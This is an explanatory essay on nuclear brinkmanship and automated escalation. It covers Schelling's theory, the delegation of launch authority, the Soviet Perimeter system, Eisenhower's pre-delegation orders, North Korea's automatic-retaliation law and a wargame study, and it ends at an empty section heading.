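# Nuclear brinkmanship and automated escalation: how machines and human psychology interact in a crisis

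## What is nuclear brinkmanship, and what does it mean to hand escalation to a machine?

In nuclear brinkmanship, each side in a crisis between nuclear-armed states deliberately raises the shared risk of a nuclear war that neither wants, until one of them gives way. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), and scholars have since used it to explain the confrontations over Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan. The conditions for such contests still exist. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and notes that arms control agreements that took decades to build have collapsed.

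A newer question is how brinkmanship changes when a leader lets a machine take some of the steps. Automated escalation is a step up in violence that a machine takes when its conditions are met, without a new human decision. The machine might control nuclear missiles, or it might be a conventional weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets, whose attack starts a larger fight. Brinkmanship depends on how much control leaders have over what happens next, so giving a machine part of that control changes the contest, though it is not obvious which side benefits.

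### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

A government can make a threat to prevent an action ("do not invade"), which strategists call deterrence, or to force one ("withdraw"), which they call compellence. Compellence is generally harder. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, a study of automated nuclear threats, give several reasons: a leader who complies is seen to give in, people tend to be more determined to keep the status quo than to change it, and a concession can leave the target weaker when the next demand arrives. Either kind of threat needs to be credible, meaning that the target believes the threatener would carry it out, or at least that the risk is too high to take.

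A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe when both rivals have second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. This situation is called mutually assured destruction, or MAD, because both countries end in ruins no matter who fires first. Suppose one of them threatens nuclear war unless the other pulls its troops out of a border province. Carrying out the threat would lead to the destruction of its own cities over a province. The other government can work this out, so it has little reason to withdraw.

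Leaders say much the same in public. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reaffirmed in November that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but announced no arms-control commitments. Anyone who takes that statement at face value has reason to doubt a deliberate nuclear threat from any of the three.

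Most scholars accept that a state can deter a nuclear attack on its homeland by threatening to retaliate. They disagree about whether nuclear threats work in less extreme cases. In statistical work and case studies cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state do more than defend itself. Scholars who think nuclear coercion can work have to explain how a threat that would be suicidal to carry out could influence anyone, and their main explanation is brinkmanship.

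### Two climbers and two drivers

Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the side making the threat does not fully control whether it is carried out. He pictured two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to push the other over, because both would fall. But as Pauly and McDermott explain in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), either can move closer to the edge, balance on one leg or dance on loose gravel, knowing the ground might give way at any moment. According to the theory, resolve decides the contest, meaning how much risk each side will bear for what is at stake. The climber who cares less about the dispute will be the first to find the danger too great and concede.

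The standard example of brinkmanship is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President John F. Kennedy wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba and put a naval quarantine around the island, which made shooting at sea more likely even though he hadn't ordered any. An American U-2 spy plane then strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems produced false reports of missiles. Neither government had planned these events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to accept the risk.

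Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who model the Cuban crisis with game theory, explain why a country might run a small risk of war rather than threaten certain war. A successful threat is never carried out, so if threats always worked, making one would do the threatener no harm, and there would be no obvious limit to how terrible it should be. In practice threats fail and accidents happen, so a sensible threatener wants the smallest threat that will work.

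Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 to each side and war is worth −99. If holding out brings war with probability *q*, the target can expect (1 − *q*) − 99*q* from holding out and 0 from yielding, so it should yield once *q* passes 1 percent. The threatener sees a 20 percent chance that the target is more stubborn than it looks and will hold out anyway. The threat therefore has an expected value of 0.8 − (0.2 × 99*q*), which is positive as long as *q* is below about 4 percent. At *q* = 1, certain war, it is −19. Brinkmanship amounts to choosing *q*, and here a risk between 1 and about 4 percent is big enough to make an ordinary target yield and small enough for the threatener to accept. Dixit and his co-authors' estimates for 1962 suggest that the two sides came very close to the brink.

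Writers on the subject also use the game of chicken, in which two cars speed toward each other and the first driver to swerve loses. One way to win is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. This differs from the story of the climbers, though people often treat the two as the same, and the difference matters once machines are involved. The climber still chooses every step and the danger comes from the gravel, whereas the driver can no longer choose and will certainly crash if the other car keeps coming. Kennedy's quarantine was like the climb, while a machine that will launch missiles whatever its owner later thinks is much closer to throwing out the steering wheel.

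This all assumes that a nuclear war could begin without anyone quite deciding on it. A contributor to *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II 5*, a collection of essays on international security, points out that Schelling's strategy relies heavily on a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about the dangers of abstract theorizing. Pauly and McDermott raise the related problem that after each mishap of 1962 a leader still had to choose whether to respond, and that leaders will always have to unless somebody has built a doomsday machine.

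Schelling described another danger, in which nobody is bluffing. A householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will, and that the other has the same fear, so firing first starts to look prudent. States in this position have a first-strike incentive, meaning that they see an advantage in attacking rather than waiting and perhaps being attacked. The advantage usually lies in damage limitation, or reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own side, chiefly by destroying enemy weapons before launch or by stopping the war early. The period in which this is still possible is the damage-limitation window. Crisis stability means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first. Secure second-strike forces help to create it, since a first strike that leaves the enemy able to retaliate gains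 very little.

### Brinkmanship among other kinds of crisis

Some confrontations between nuclear powers don't work like the climbers on the cliff. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises into four models, based on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders control escalation.

| Model | Incentive for first use | Leaders' control | What tends to decide the outcome | Example |
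|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Strong | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Strong | Conventional forces at first, nuclear forces higher up | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Weak | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Weak | Nuclear forces | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

Kargil is an example of a crisis under strong control. Pakistan had sent troops across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and under its nuclear posture it openly threatened to use nuclear weapons first against a stronger Indian army. India fought back with ground troops and aircraft but forbade its air force to cross the line, even though this meant heavier casualties. Pakistan's red lines were fairly clear, the two governments kept talking, and the fighting stayed well away from nuclear forces and their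 command centers. The main danger was that Pakistan would choose to use a nuclear weapon, and people worried less that both governments would lose control of events.

Bell and Macdonald treat command arrangements as one of the things that determine control. If a machine can escalate without a fresh decision, control is weaker by definition, so automation should make a crisis like Doklam more like Cuba, and a crisis like Kargil more like a firestorm. This is an inference from their scheme, and they did not test it.

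### How much of the decision can a leader give away?

Leaders can delegate escalation to machines to different degrees, the mildest being to make the decision themselves on a machine's advice. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how American early-warning systems already work this way. Semi-automated technology detects and tracks possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the results. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links used to order or restrain the use of nuclear weapons. AI could do more of this work. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

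The leader formally keeps the whole decision. But in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what human control means if decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the timeline so much that they need it to keep up. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

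Launch on warning goes further, in that a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an incoming attack, before the first warheads can land and destroy them on the ground. A leader still gives the order, but the decision is mostly whether to believe the warning, and there is little time to make it. A land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, checking the signal and briefing the leader use up much of that.

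Under pre-delegation, a leader authorizes officers in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as losing contact with the capital. The leader decides once, when setting the conditions. After that, the officer decides whether to fire, and may hold back or fire too soon. Pakistan's arrangements at the time of Kargil leaned toward pre-delegation. Bell and Macdonald judge that these arrangements made Pakistan's threat of first use more believable but accidental use more likely, which is the usual trade-off in brinkmanship.

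A machine can also control when launch authority is transferred. The known example is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", which would give that authority to an officer in a protected bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership. The officer could still refuse to fire, but he would have to decide based on the machine's evidence, cut off from the people best able to tell him whether it was wrong.

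In the most automated case, the machine launches by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz define such a system as one that could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention once somebody turns it on. They add that people still make choices, because they have to design the system and activate it, and can decline to use an override if the designers included one. But nearly all these choices come before the crisis reaches its worst point, when nobody yet knows what that point will look like. Such a system doesn't need AI, since fixed rules and a few sensors would be enough. A machine-learning system, which infers its behavior from patterns in data, would be harder to inspect, and there is almost no data on nuclear war to train it with.

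No public evidence shows that any nuclear power has given launch authority to AI. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* stated in November 2026 that none had. The outlet is a weak authority, but its claim is consistent with what better-placed observers describe. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, an interview from mid-2026, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that putting AI into nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Governments keep the details of these systems secret, so the lack of public evidence offers only limited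 reassurance.

### The conventional route to a nuclear crisis

Discussions of "AI and nuclear war" often conflate automating the launch of nuclear weapons with letting conventional weapons act on their own in a fight that may later turn nuclear. An autonomous weapon, which can be entirely conventional, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A government could leave every nuclear decision to humans and still send such weapons into a crisis, where one of them could sink a ship or destroy a radar that the enemy also uses to watch for missiles. The enemy might then hit back harder, and after a few more exchanges both leaders could face a decision about using nuclear weapons that neither meant to face.

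Local forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy had to decide what the shot meant. An autonomous air-defense battery with standing orders to fire on intruders could produce the same incident. At Kargil, India accepted casualties to avoid crossing the Line of Control, and an autonomous aircraft that followed a target across it would have undone that restraint. Strategists call a deliberate act "inadvertent escalation" when the actor does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. A government that deploys such a weapon may be escalating in this way.

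The weapon could also be software. Security experts in a US–China dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, The Straits Times, 2026). The affected government would struggle to tell an attack from a system that had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions, or been hijacked by a third party.

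An autonomous conventional weapon creates the kind of risk Schelling described. It makes nuclear war more likely but not certain, and leaders can still choose how to respond after each unintended escalation. An automated nuclear launcher removes their final choice, whether to launch.

Militaries are also much further along with AI in conventional war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reported. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, so by his account the tools advise people and are not autonomous weapons. But the nuclear pledges would not stop a government from using autonomous weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should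 keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a state could honor that agreement even if its autonomous drones started a war.

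## Why would a leader hand escalation to a machine, and has anyone done so?

A leader who hands escalation to a machine, or to an officer with standing orders, gives up the chance to reconsider. Several governments have accepted this in some form, usually because they doubted that anyone would be alive and able to communicate an order to retaliate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, predict more generally that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more attractive it will find automation. A government that is sure it can retaliate would gain a little speed from automating but take on a new risk of accidents. One that expects to lose its missiles or command posts within half an hour has more reason to accept that risk.

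Horowitz and colleagues base part of their argument on the errors a warning system can make, which are reporting an attack that isn't happening and missing one that is. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait for better evidence, since it can survive a missed warning and hit back later, but a country with a few vulnerable missiles can't safely wait. They cite research that found Chinese officials worried more about missing an American surprise attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worried more about false alarms. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since 2019, which by the same argument should make automation less tempting to Beijing.

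### What a leader might gain

A "decapitation" strike aims to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Where one person holds all the authority to launch, killing that person might prevent any response, and automatic retaliation removes this incentive to attack. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the period, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a strike in the late 1970s. NATO was then preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in Europe. In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defense department, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

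Even a leader who survives may have too little time to decide. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, told the same interviewers that satellites would detect American missiles at launch, but radar would confirm the attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. Moscow could send a launch order to every site in 13 seconds, which in his view left enough time even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. Missiles fired from West Germany would have arrived much sooner. Russia still has gaps in its warning system. *Early warning*, an inventory of its satellites and radars, lists four satellites that may have been working in January 2026 and estimates that reliable detection would probably need ten.

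A government can save time by automating the steps around a decision while leaving the decision itself to people. Both American and Russian missiles could reportedly switch from peacetime settings to wartime targets in ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues note that this speed gives leaders more time to weigh an ambiguous warning, but that fewer steps also mean fewer chances for someone to catch a mistake.

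Leaders also worry about their own officers. A general with launch authority might use it without permission, refuse to use it, or turn it against the leader who gave it to him. An automated force needs only a few trusted people, and Horowitz and colleagues think this could appeal to a regime that fears a coup.

A leader might also automate escalation for fear of losing a conventional war quickly. A state facing a stronger army may rely on nuclear weapons to compensate, but doubt that it could order their use before the enemy overran its forces or cut its communications. It could announce that an attack on its air defenses, for example, would automatically trigger nuclear escalation, hoping that the enemy would attack fewer targets or stay out of the war altogether.

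Such an announcement is also an attempt at coercion, since the government is publicly limiting its own ability to back down. But automation is largely software, which is hard to show to an enemy. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates and can't prove it to a driver in the game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether automated threats persuade anyone. The governments that actually delegated, however, mostly kept quiet about it, so coercion can't have been their main reason.

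### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to people rather than machines, and his papers show that he struggled to decide how much to delegate. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the process from the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for the air defense of American territory. The National Security Archive, which obtained many of the documents, describes the nuclear use that presidents allowed against incoming bombers as "almost automatic".

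In May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorization, and officials spent about three years turning it into instructions for commanders. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak, and thought allies might then restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower proposed that only six or seven top commanders read the instructions, and that each certify he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they all understood the orders the same way.

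The finished instructions covered a submarine missile attack on the United States, a nuclear attack on American territory, and large attacks on major American forces abroad. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or the president's stand-in. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the version for the bomber force, included as one condition an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States combined with a complete loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

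The instructions for forces overseas mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If the Soviets and their allies had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Burr reports that Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted the risk because he did not expect the Soviets to make decisions that would lead to their own destruction. He also trusted his commanders not to exceed their orders.

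Loss of contact was a weak safeguard because communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day in peacetime. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, passed similar authority down to subordinates whose own links to Hawaii often failed as well. The remaining safeguard was an officer's judgment about whether a "major" assault was under way. For a machine to do the same job, somebody would have to define "major" as a measurable threshold years in advance, and the machine could not judge whether that threshold made sense in the actual crisis.

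Historians learned of the instructions in the early 1980s. Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept them in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The newspaper's sources said during the Clinton years that parts of the arrangement still existed. The orders could not have deterred Moscow, which had never heard of them, but they let someone fire if Washington was destroyed.

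### Soviet weapons in Cuba

The Soviet Union created a similar risk in Cuba in 1962, partly because of geography. Besides the long-range missiles that caused the crisis, Soviet troops on the island had nearly a hundred smaller nuclear warheads for cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and bombers. American officials planning an invasion did not know these warheads had arrived, and the invading troops might have faced nuclear attack on the beaches.

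General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had permission to use the Lunas if the Americans invaded and he could not reach Moscow. Gribkov's account relied on oral instructions that Khrushchev had supposedly given in the summer of 1962. The documents are less clear. The defense ministry drafted an order along these lines that September, but the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. On October 27, the most dangerous day of the crisis, Moscow told Pliyev not to use any nuclear weapons without its approval.

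Even if Pliyev never had permission, he had the weapons, and Moscow was thousands of miles away. When officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 that same day, they showed that they could take a grave step on their own. Korobushin, who disagreed with the whole adventure, told Hines and colleagues that the two countries had never come closer to nuclear war. Washington didn't know about the warheads, so they could not make Kennedy more cautious, and Khrushchev was running an extra risk without gaining any bargaining power.

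### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", came closest to automating the whole decision. Accounts differ in detail, but most of them describe this sequence:

1. The leadership turns the system on during a crisis. In normal times it stays off.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they register one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the General Staff, the military's central command.
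4. If the link is dead, the system transfers launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes to the missiles below.

Perimeter also had a waiting period of between 15 minutes and an hour. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system would hand over authority if nobody ordered it to stop within that time. A 2009 *Wired* account, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, says that Perimeter would shut itself down if the link to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared during the waiting period. If the link went dead, it would transfer authority at once. On the *Wired* account, an earthquake and a broken cable could therefore together put the decision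 in an officer's hands within moments.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russia's arsenal, reports that the command rockets could transmit for 20 to 50 minutes and that missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. The chapter lists three conditions for retaliation without a direct order from the leader: loss of contact with him, nuclear explosions on national territory, and his authorization, given earlier in the crisis. So the leader still made a decision, but he made it before he knew whether an attack was coming.

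The main dispute is whether the officers in the bunker were really part of the design. Korobushin told his interviewers in December 1992 that the Soviet system would launch all surviving missiles without anyone needing to push a button, even if every command center and leader had been lost. When they asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said that the system was off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

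Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave a different account nine months later. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, including its sensors, and that his institute's director and a senior party official had approved it. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same man who had described it as a working system.

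Surikov's version is probably closer to the truth. Korobushin had more reason to claim that the system was in service than Surikov, its inventor, had to deny it. Korobushin was answering a question about American plans to target the Soviet leadership and wanted to show that they would have failed. His memory for detail was also imperfect, as he named the wrong man as the Soviet commander in Cuba. The reference chapter also says that the fully automatic version apparently never entered service, and explains that the designers' plan might have left nobody able to stop the sequence once it had started. But the chapter relies on only a few open reports, and Soviet command arrangements remain poorly documented.

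The Soviet government did not tell Washington about Perimeter, which suggests that the system was not meant as a deterrent. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who received an unclear warning of an American attack would feel pressure to launch before he lost his missiles. If he could turn on Perimeter and trust it to retaliate after his death, he could wait. Surikov's interview suggests why this reassurance mattered. He said that the Soviets actually preferred to strike first, because people who knew the command system doubted that it would survive an American attack.

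Soviet engineers also used automation to restrain the leader. The supreme commander could send a launch order only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defense minister would both have had to order the central command post to create that signal by hand, so he could not start a nuclear war alone.

Little is known about Perimeter's current state. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that it was still in place. The reference chapter, from the early 2000s, describes it as a backup communications channel whose rockets fly only on a human order. The Moscow Times (2020), reporting on President Vladimir Putin's plans to modernize nuclear command, referred to reports that Perimeter would automatically launch missiles after an attack on Russia. This could mean the rejected trigger, the version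 with officers in the bunker, or something newer, and Russia has not explained which.

### North Korea's automatic retaliation

Unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea has told its enemies about its plan. Under a law its parliament passed in September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that no earlier North Korean law had included such a provision. The same law reserves every decision about using nuclear weapons to the leader, Kim Jong Un.

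The word "automatically" may not refer to a machine. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) suggests that Kim would probably have a pre-recorded or pre-programmed order, which his staff would send to commanders if he feared that an attack was about to kill him. The law also has a command group appointed by Kim help him at every stage from decision to launch. The analysts think the plan leaves these people little room to reconsider, but people would still have to transmit the order and fire the missiles.

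Each of Kim's alternatives would have reduced his power at home. He could have named a successor with authority to launch, but that person might become a rival, or might decline to retaliate in order to save his own life. He could have given his generals conditional authority, but he has replaced senior officers much more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests he doesn't trust them much. A prearranged order lets him keep control of the decision for as long as he lives. Such an order also fits Horowitz and colleagues' prediction, since North Korea has a small arsenal and South Korea's strategy openly includes strikes on the North's leaders.

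According to 38 North, the arrangement has a serious weakness. If everything depends on one man and one order, enemies have a strong reason to attack Kim and his means of giving the order at the same time, and may bet that the order would never get through. Kim, knowing this, might fire early. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains that the law also permits nuclear use in other circumstances, including when it is "operationally unavoidable" to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative. That condition looks like a response to the danger of losing a conventional war.

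In March 2026 North Korea amended its constitution. Drawing on South Korean press reports, Bulin describes a new article that lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear forces' command (*North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*). The government posted the full text online in November, and Reddy found that it confirmed earlier reports of the changes (*North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, 2026). Bulin links the amendment to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events may explain the timing of the new article, but the clause on automatic retaliation predates it by more than three years. The new article gives authority to people, which moves North Korea closer to ordinary pre-delegation than to a dead hand.

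### What players did when they feared for their command system

These cases are few, and most of the records are secret or unreliable. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer instead ran a wargame with 580 people for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor over a border region. About 71 percent of the players were American, more than half were senior professionals, and 16 percent had nuclear expertise.

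The researchers randomly assigned each team one, both or neither of two conditions. In the first, the team was told it had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In the second, it was told that the neighbor had such a weapon against the team's own NC3, and that there was no clear way to fix the weakness. All the teams wrote a response to a limited incursion, and most then wrote another to a full invasion in which the neighbor was considering nuclear first use.

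No team used nuclear weapons in the limited crisis. In the invasion, 9 percent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Among teams with that weapon, 21 percent of those with no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of those with one. None of the teams that had only the weakness did, and 60 percent of their players in the limited crisis and 48 percent in the invasion said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

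Schneider and colleagues found, however, that "many teams" responded to fear for their NC3 by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, and would tell the neighbor so, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. A team with no cyber weapon of its own planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

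The study gives no figure for how often this happened. Its response form listed sixteen actions to tick, such as nuclear alert and air attack, but not delegation, so the researchers found these plans in what teams wrote in their own words. This makes it impossible to say how much more often vulnerable teams delegated than others did. But the players came up with the idea themselves, which is some evidence that it occurs to people easily when they fear losing the ability to retaliate.

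Real leaders might behave differently. Each team made only one move per scenario, against an opponent who never responded, and the cyber weapon was deliberately more powerful than any likely to exist. The players also had no reason to worry about a coup. If anything, their plans show that educated people who trust one another and have no dictatorship to protect can still choose automation after an hour or two of discussion.

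### Should the United States build a dead hand?

In 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued publicly for automation. They said that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. To preserve deterrence, they wrote, the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025).

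One objection is that the machine might be wrong, given the record of false alarms and the lack of data to train it on. *Out of the Loop Again* also presents the more favorable view that AI could improve early warning by quickly sorting through large amounts of data. But a president could have that benefit without letting the system fire anything.

The other objection is that no president would agree to it. Horowitz and colleagues expect military organizations to strongly prefer human control over nuclear weapons, and think cautious bureaucracies are unlikely to adopt AI early for such work. The Cold War record mostly supports them. Eisenhower spent years narrowing the authority he gave to a few commanders he trusted. Akhromeev had a working design for an automatic trigger when Soviet leaders were badly frightened of an American first strike, and he apparently turned it down. The United States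 also has less need of a dead hand than most countries, because an attacker would have to find its missile submarines as well as kill its president to prevent retaliation.

This objection assumes that handing the decision to a machine means giving up power, so it is weaker for a leader like Kim, who may be choosing between a machine and a general he suspects of wanting him dead. He also loses nothing personally if the machine acts only after he has been killed. An American president can expect the next person in the legal line of succession to take over, so the same arrangement would take the decision away from someone who is still alive to make it.

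## Does an automated threat work better in a contest of nerves?

A dead hand protects a government against an attack that kills its leaders. A leader could also use such a machine to coerce a rival, by switching it on, telling the rival about it, and making a demand. The argument for doing so is that a person who threatens nuclear war can back out at the last moment, and the rival knows it. If nobody can stop the machine, the rival gains nothing by waiting for the leader's nerve to fail. Strategists have debated this argument since around 1960, and researchers have recently tested part of it on the British public and members of Parliament.

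### Schelling's little black box

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel and a device that would certainly provoke total war. The owner sets the box down and tells the Russians the odds. The wheel spins once a day, and the wrong combination starts the war. The box keeps running until the Russians meet the owner's demands, and the owner cannot stop it.

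The Russians might doubt that anyone would choose to start a nuclear war over the dispute, but with the box running, war can start without anyone choosing it. Schelling thought this especially useful for compellence. A driver can deter another from using a road by parking across it, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. But forcing an opponent to withdraw usually means starting something harmful that continues until the opponent complies, as the box does by creating a small daily risk.

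Schelling added in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is. Suppose the wheel has a 1 percent chance of starting a war each day. If the owner can switch it off, the Russians might hold out for a week, at a total risk of about 7 percent, hoping he loses his nerve first. If he can't, waiting only adds risk, which reaches 26 percent after a month, so a government that expects to give in eventually should do so on the first day.

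The daily risk has to be small because even a prompt surrender takes time. Schelling illustrated this with a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will slow down only when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to survive the seconds it takes the hitchhiker to understand and obey. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat, because no speed would carry a moderate risk.

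Most proposals for automated nuclear launch resemble that second car. The machine fires only when the enemy crosses a line. This could deter an enemy from crossing the line, but it puts no daily pressure on an enemy who has already crossed it and is staying put.

The box also needs a way to register that the Russians have complied. If it relies on its owner to report this, he can stop it at any time with a false report, and the Russians can work that out. If it relies on sensors, somebody has to turn a demand such as "leave Hungary" into measurements, and a faulty reading could keep the wheel spinning after the troops have left.

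### When does a risk of war make the other side yield?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that yielding would mean a loss of 1 for the target and war would mean a loss of 20. If resisting brings a 3 percent risk of war, the expected loss is 3 percent of 20, or 0.6, so the target resists. At 8 percent, the expected loss is 1.6, so the target yields. The two choices are equally bad at 5 percent, so the threat works only if the risk is higher than that.

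Now suppose that half of the 8 percent risk comes from faults in the machine that would remain even if the target gave in. Resisting still has an expected loss of 1.6. Yielding now carries a 4 percent risk of a war with a loss of 20 and a 96 percent chance of losing only the prize, so its expected loss is 0.8 + 0.96, or 1.76. The target resists again, even though the total danger hasn't changed.

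| Risk of war if the target resists | Risk of war if it yields | Expected cost of resisting | Expected cost of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0.6 | 1 | Resist |
| 8% | 0% | 1.6 | 1 | Yield |
| 8% | 4% | 1.6 | 1.76 | Resist |

The risk of an accident gives a threatener leverage only if the target can remove that risk by yielding. With a permanent 4 percent risk of accident, this target would yield only if the total risk from resisting exceeded 8.8 percent. If the faults added to the original 8 percent, resisting would carry a risk of about 11.7 percent, and the target would yield. But it would have yielded to the original 8 percent alone, so the faults would not have changed its decision.

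The side making the threat also risks an accidental war. Suppose it values the prize at 1 and war at −20. If the target is certain to yield, the threat is worth 1 with a machine that never misfires, but only 0.16 on average with a 4 percent chance of an accident. At about 4.8 percent, the machine is not worth switching on. Schelling called this the risk of "inadvertent fulfillment" and compared it to a watchdog meant to bite trespassers that sometimes bites a visitor.

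A lot therefore depends on what happens to the machine after the crisis. If its owner will clearly dismantle it once the dispute is settled, fear of a malfunction gives the target a reason to settle quickly. If the owner means to keep it running for years as a general deterrent, conceding won't make the target much safer. The target may also suspect that an owner who wins with the machine will use it again.

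### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

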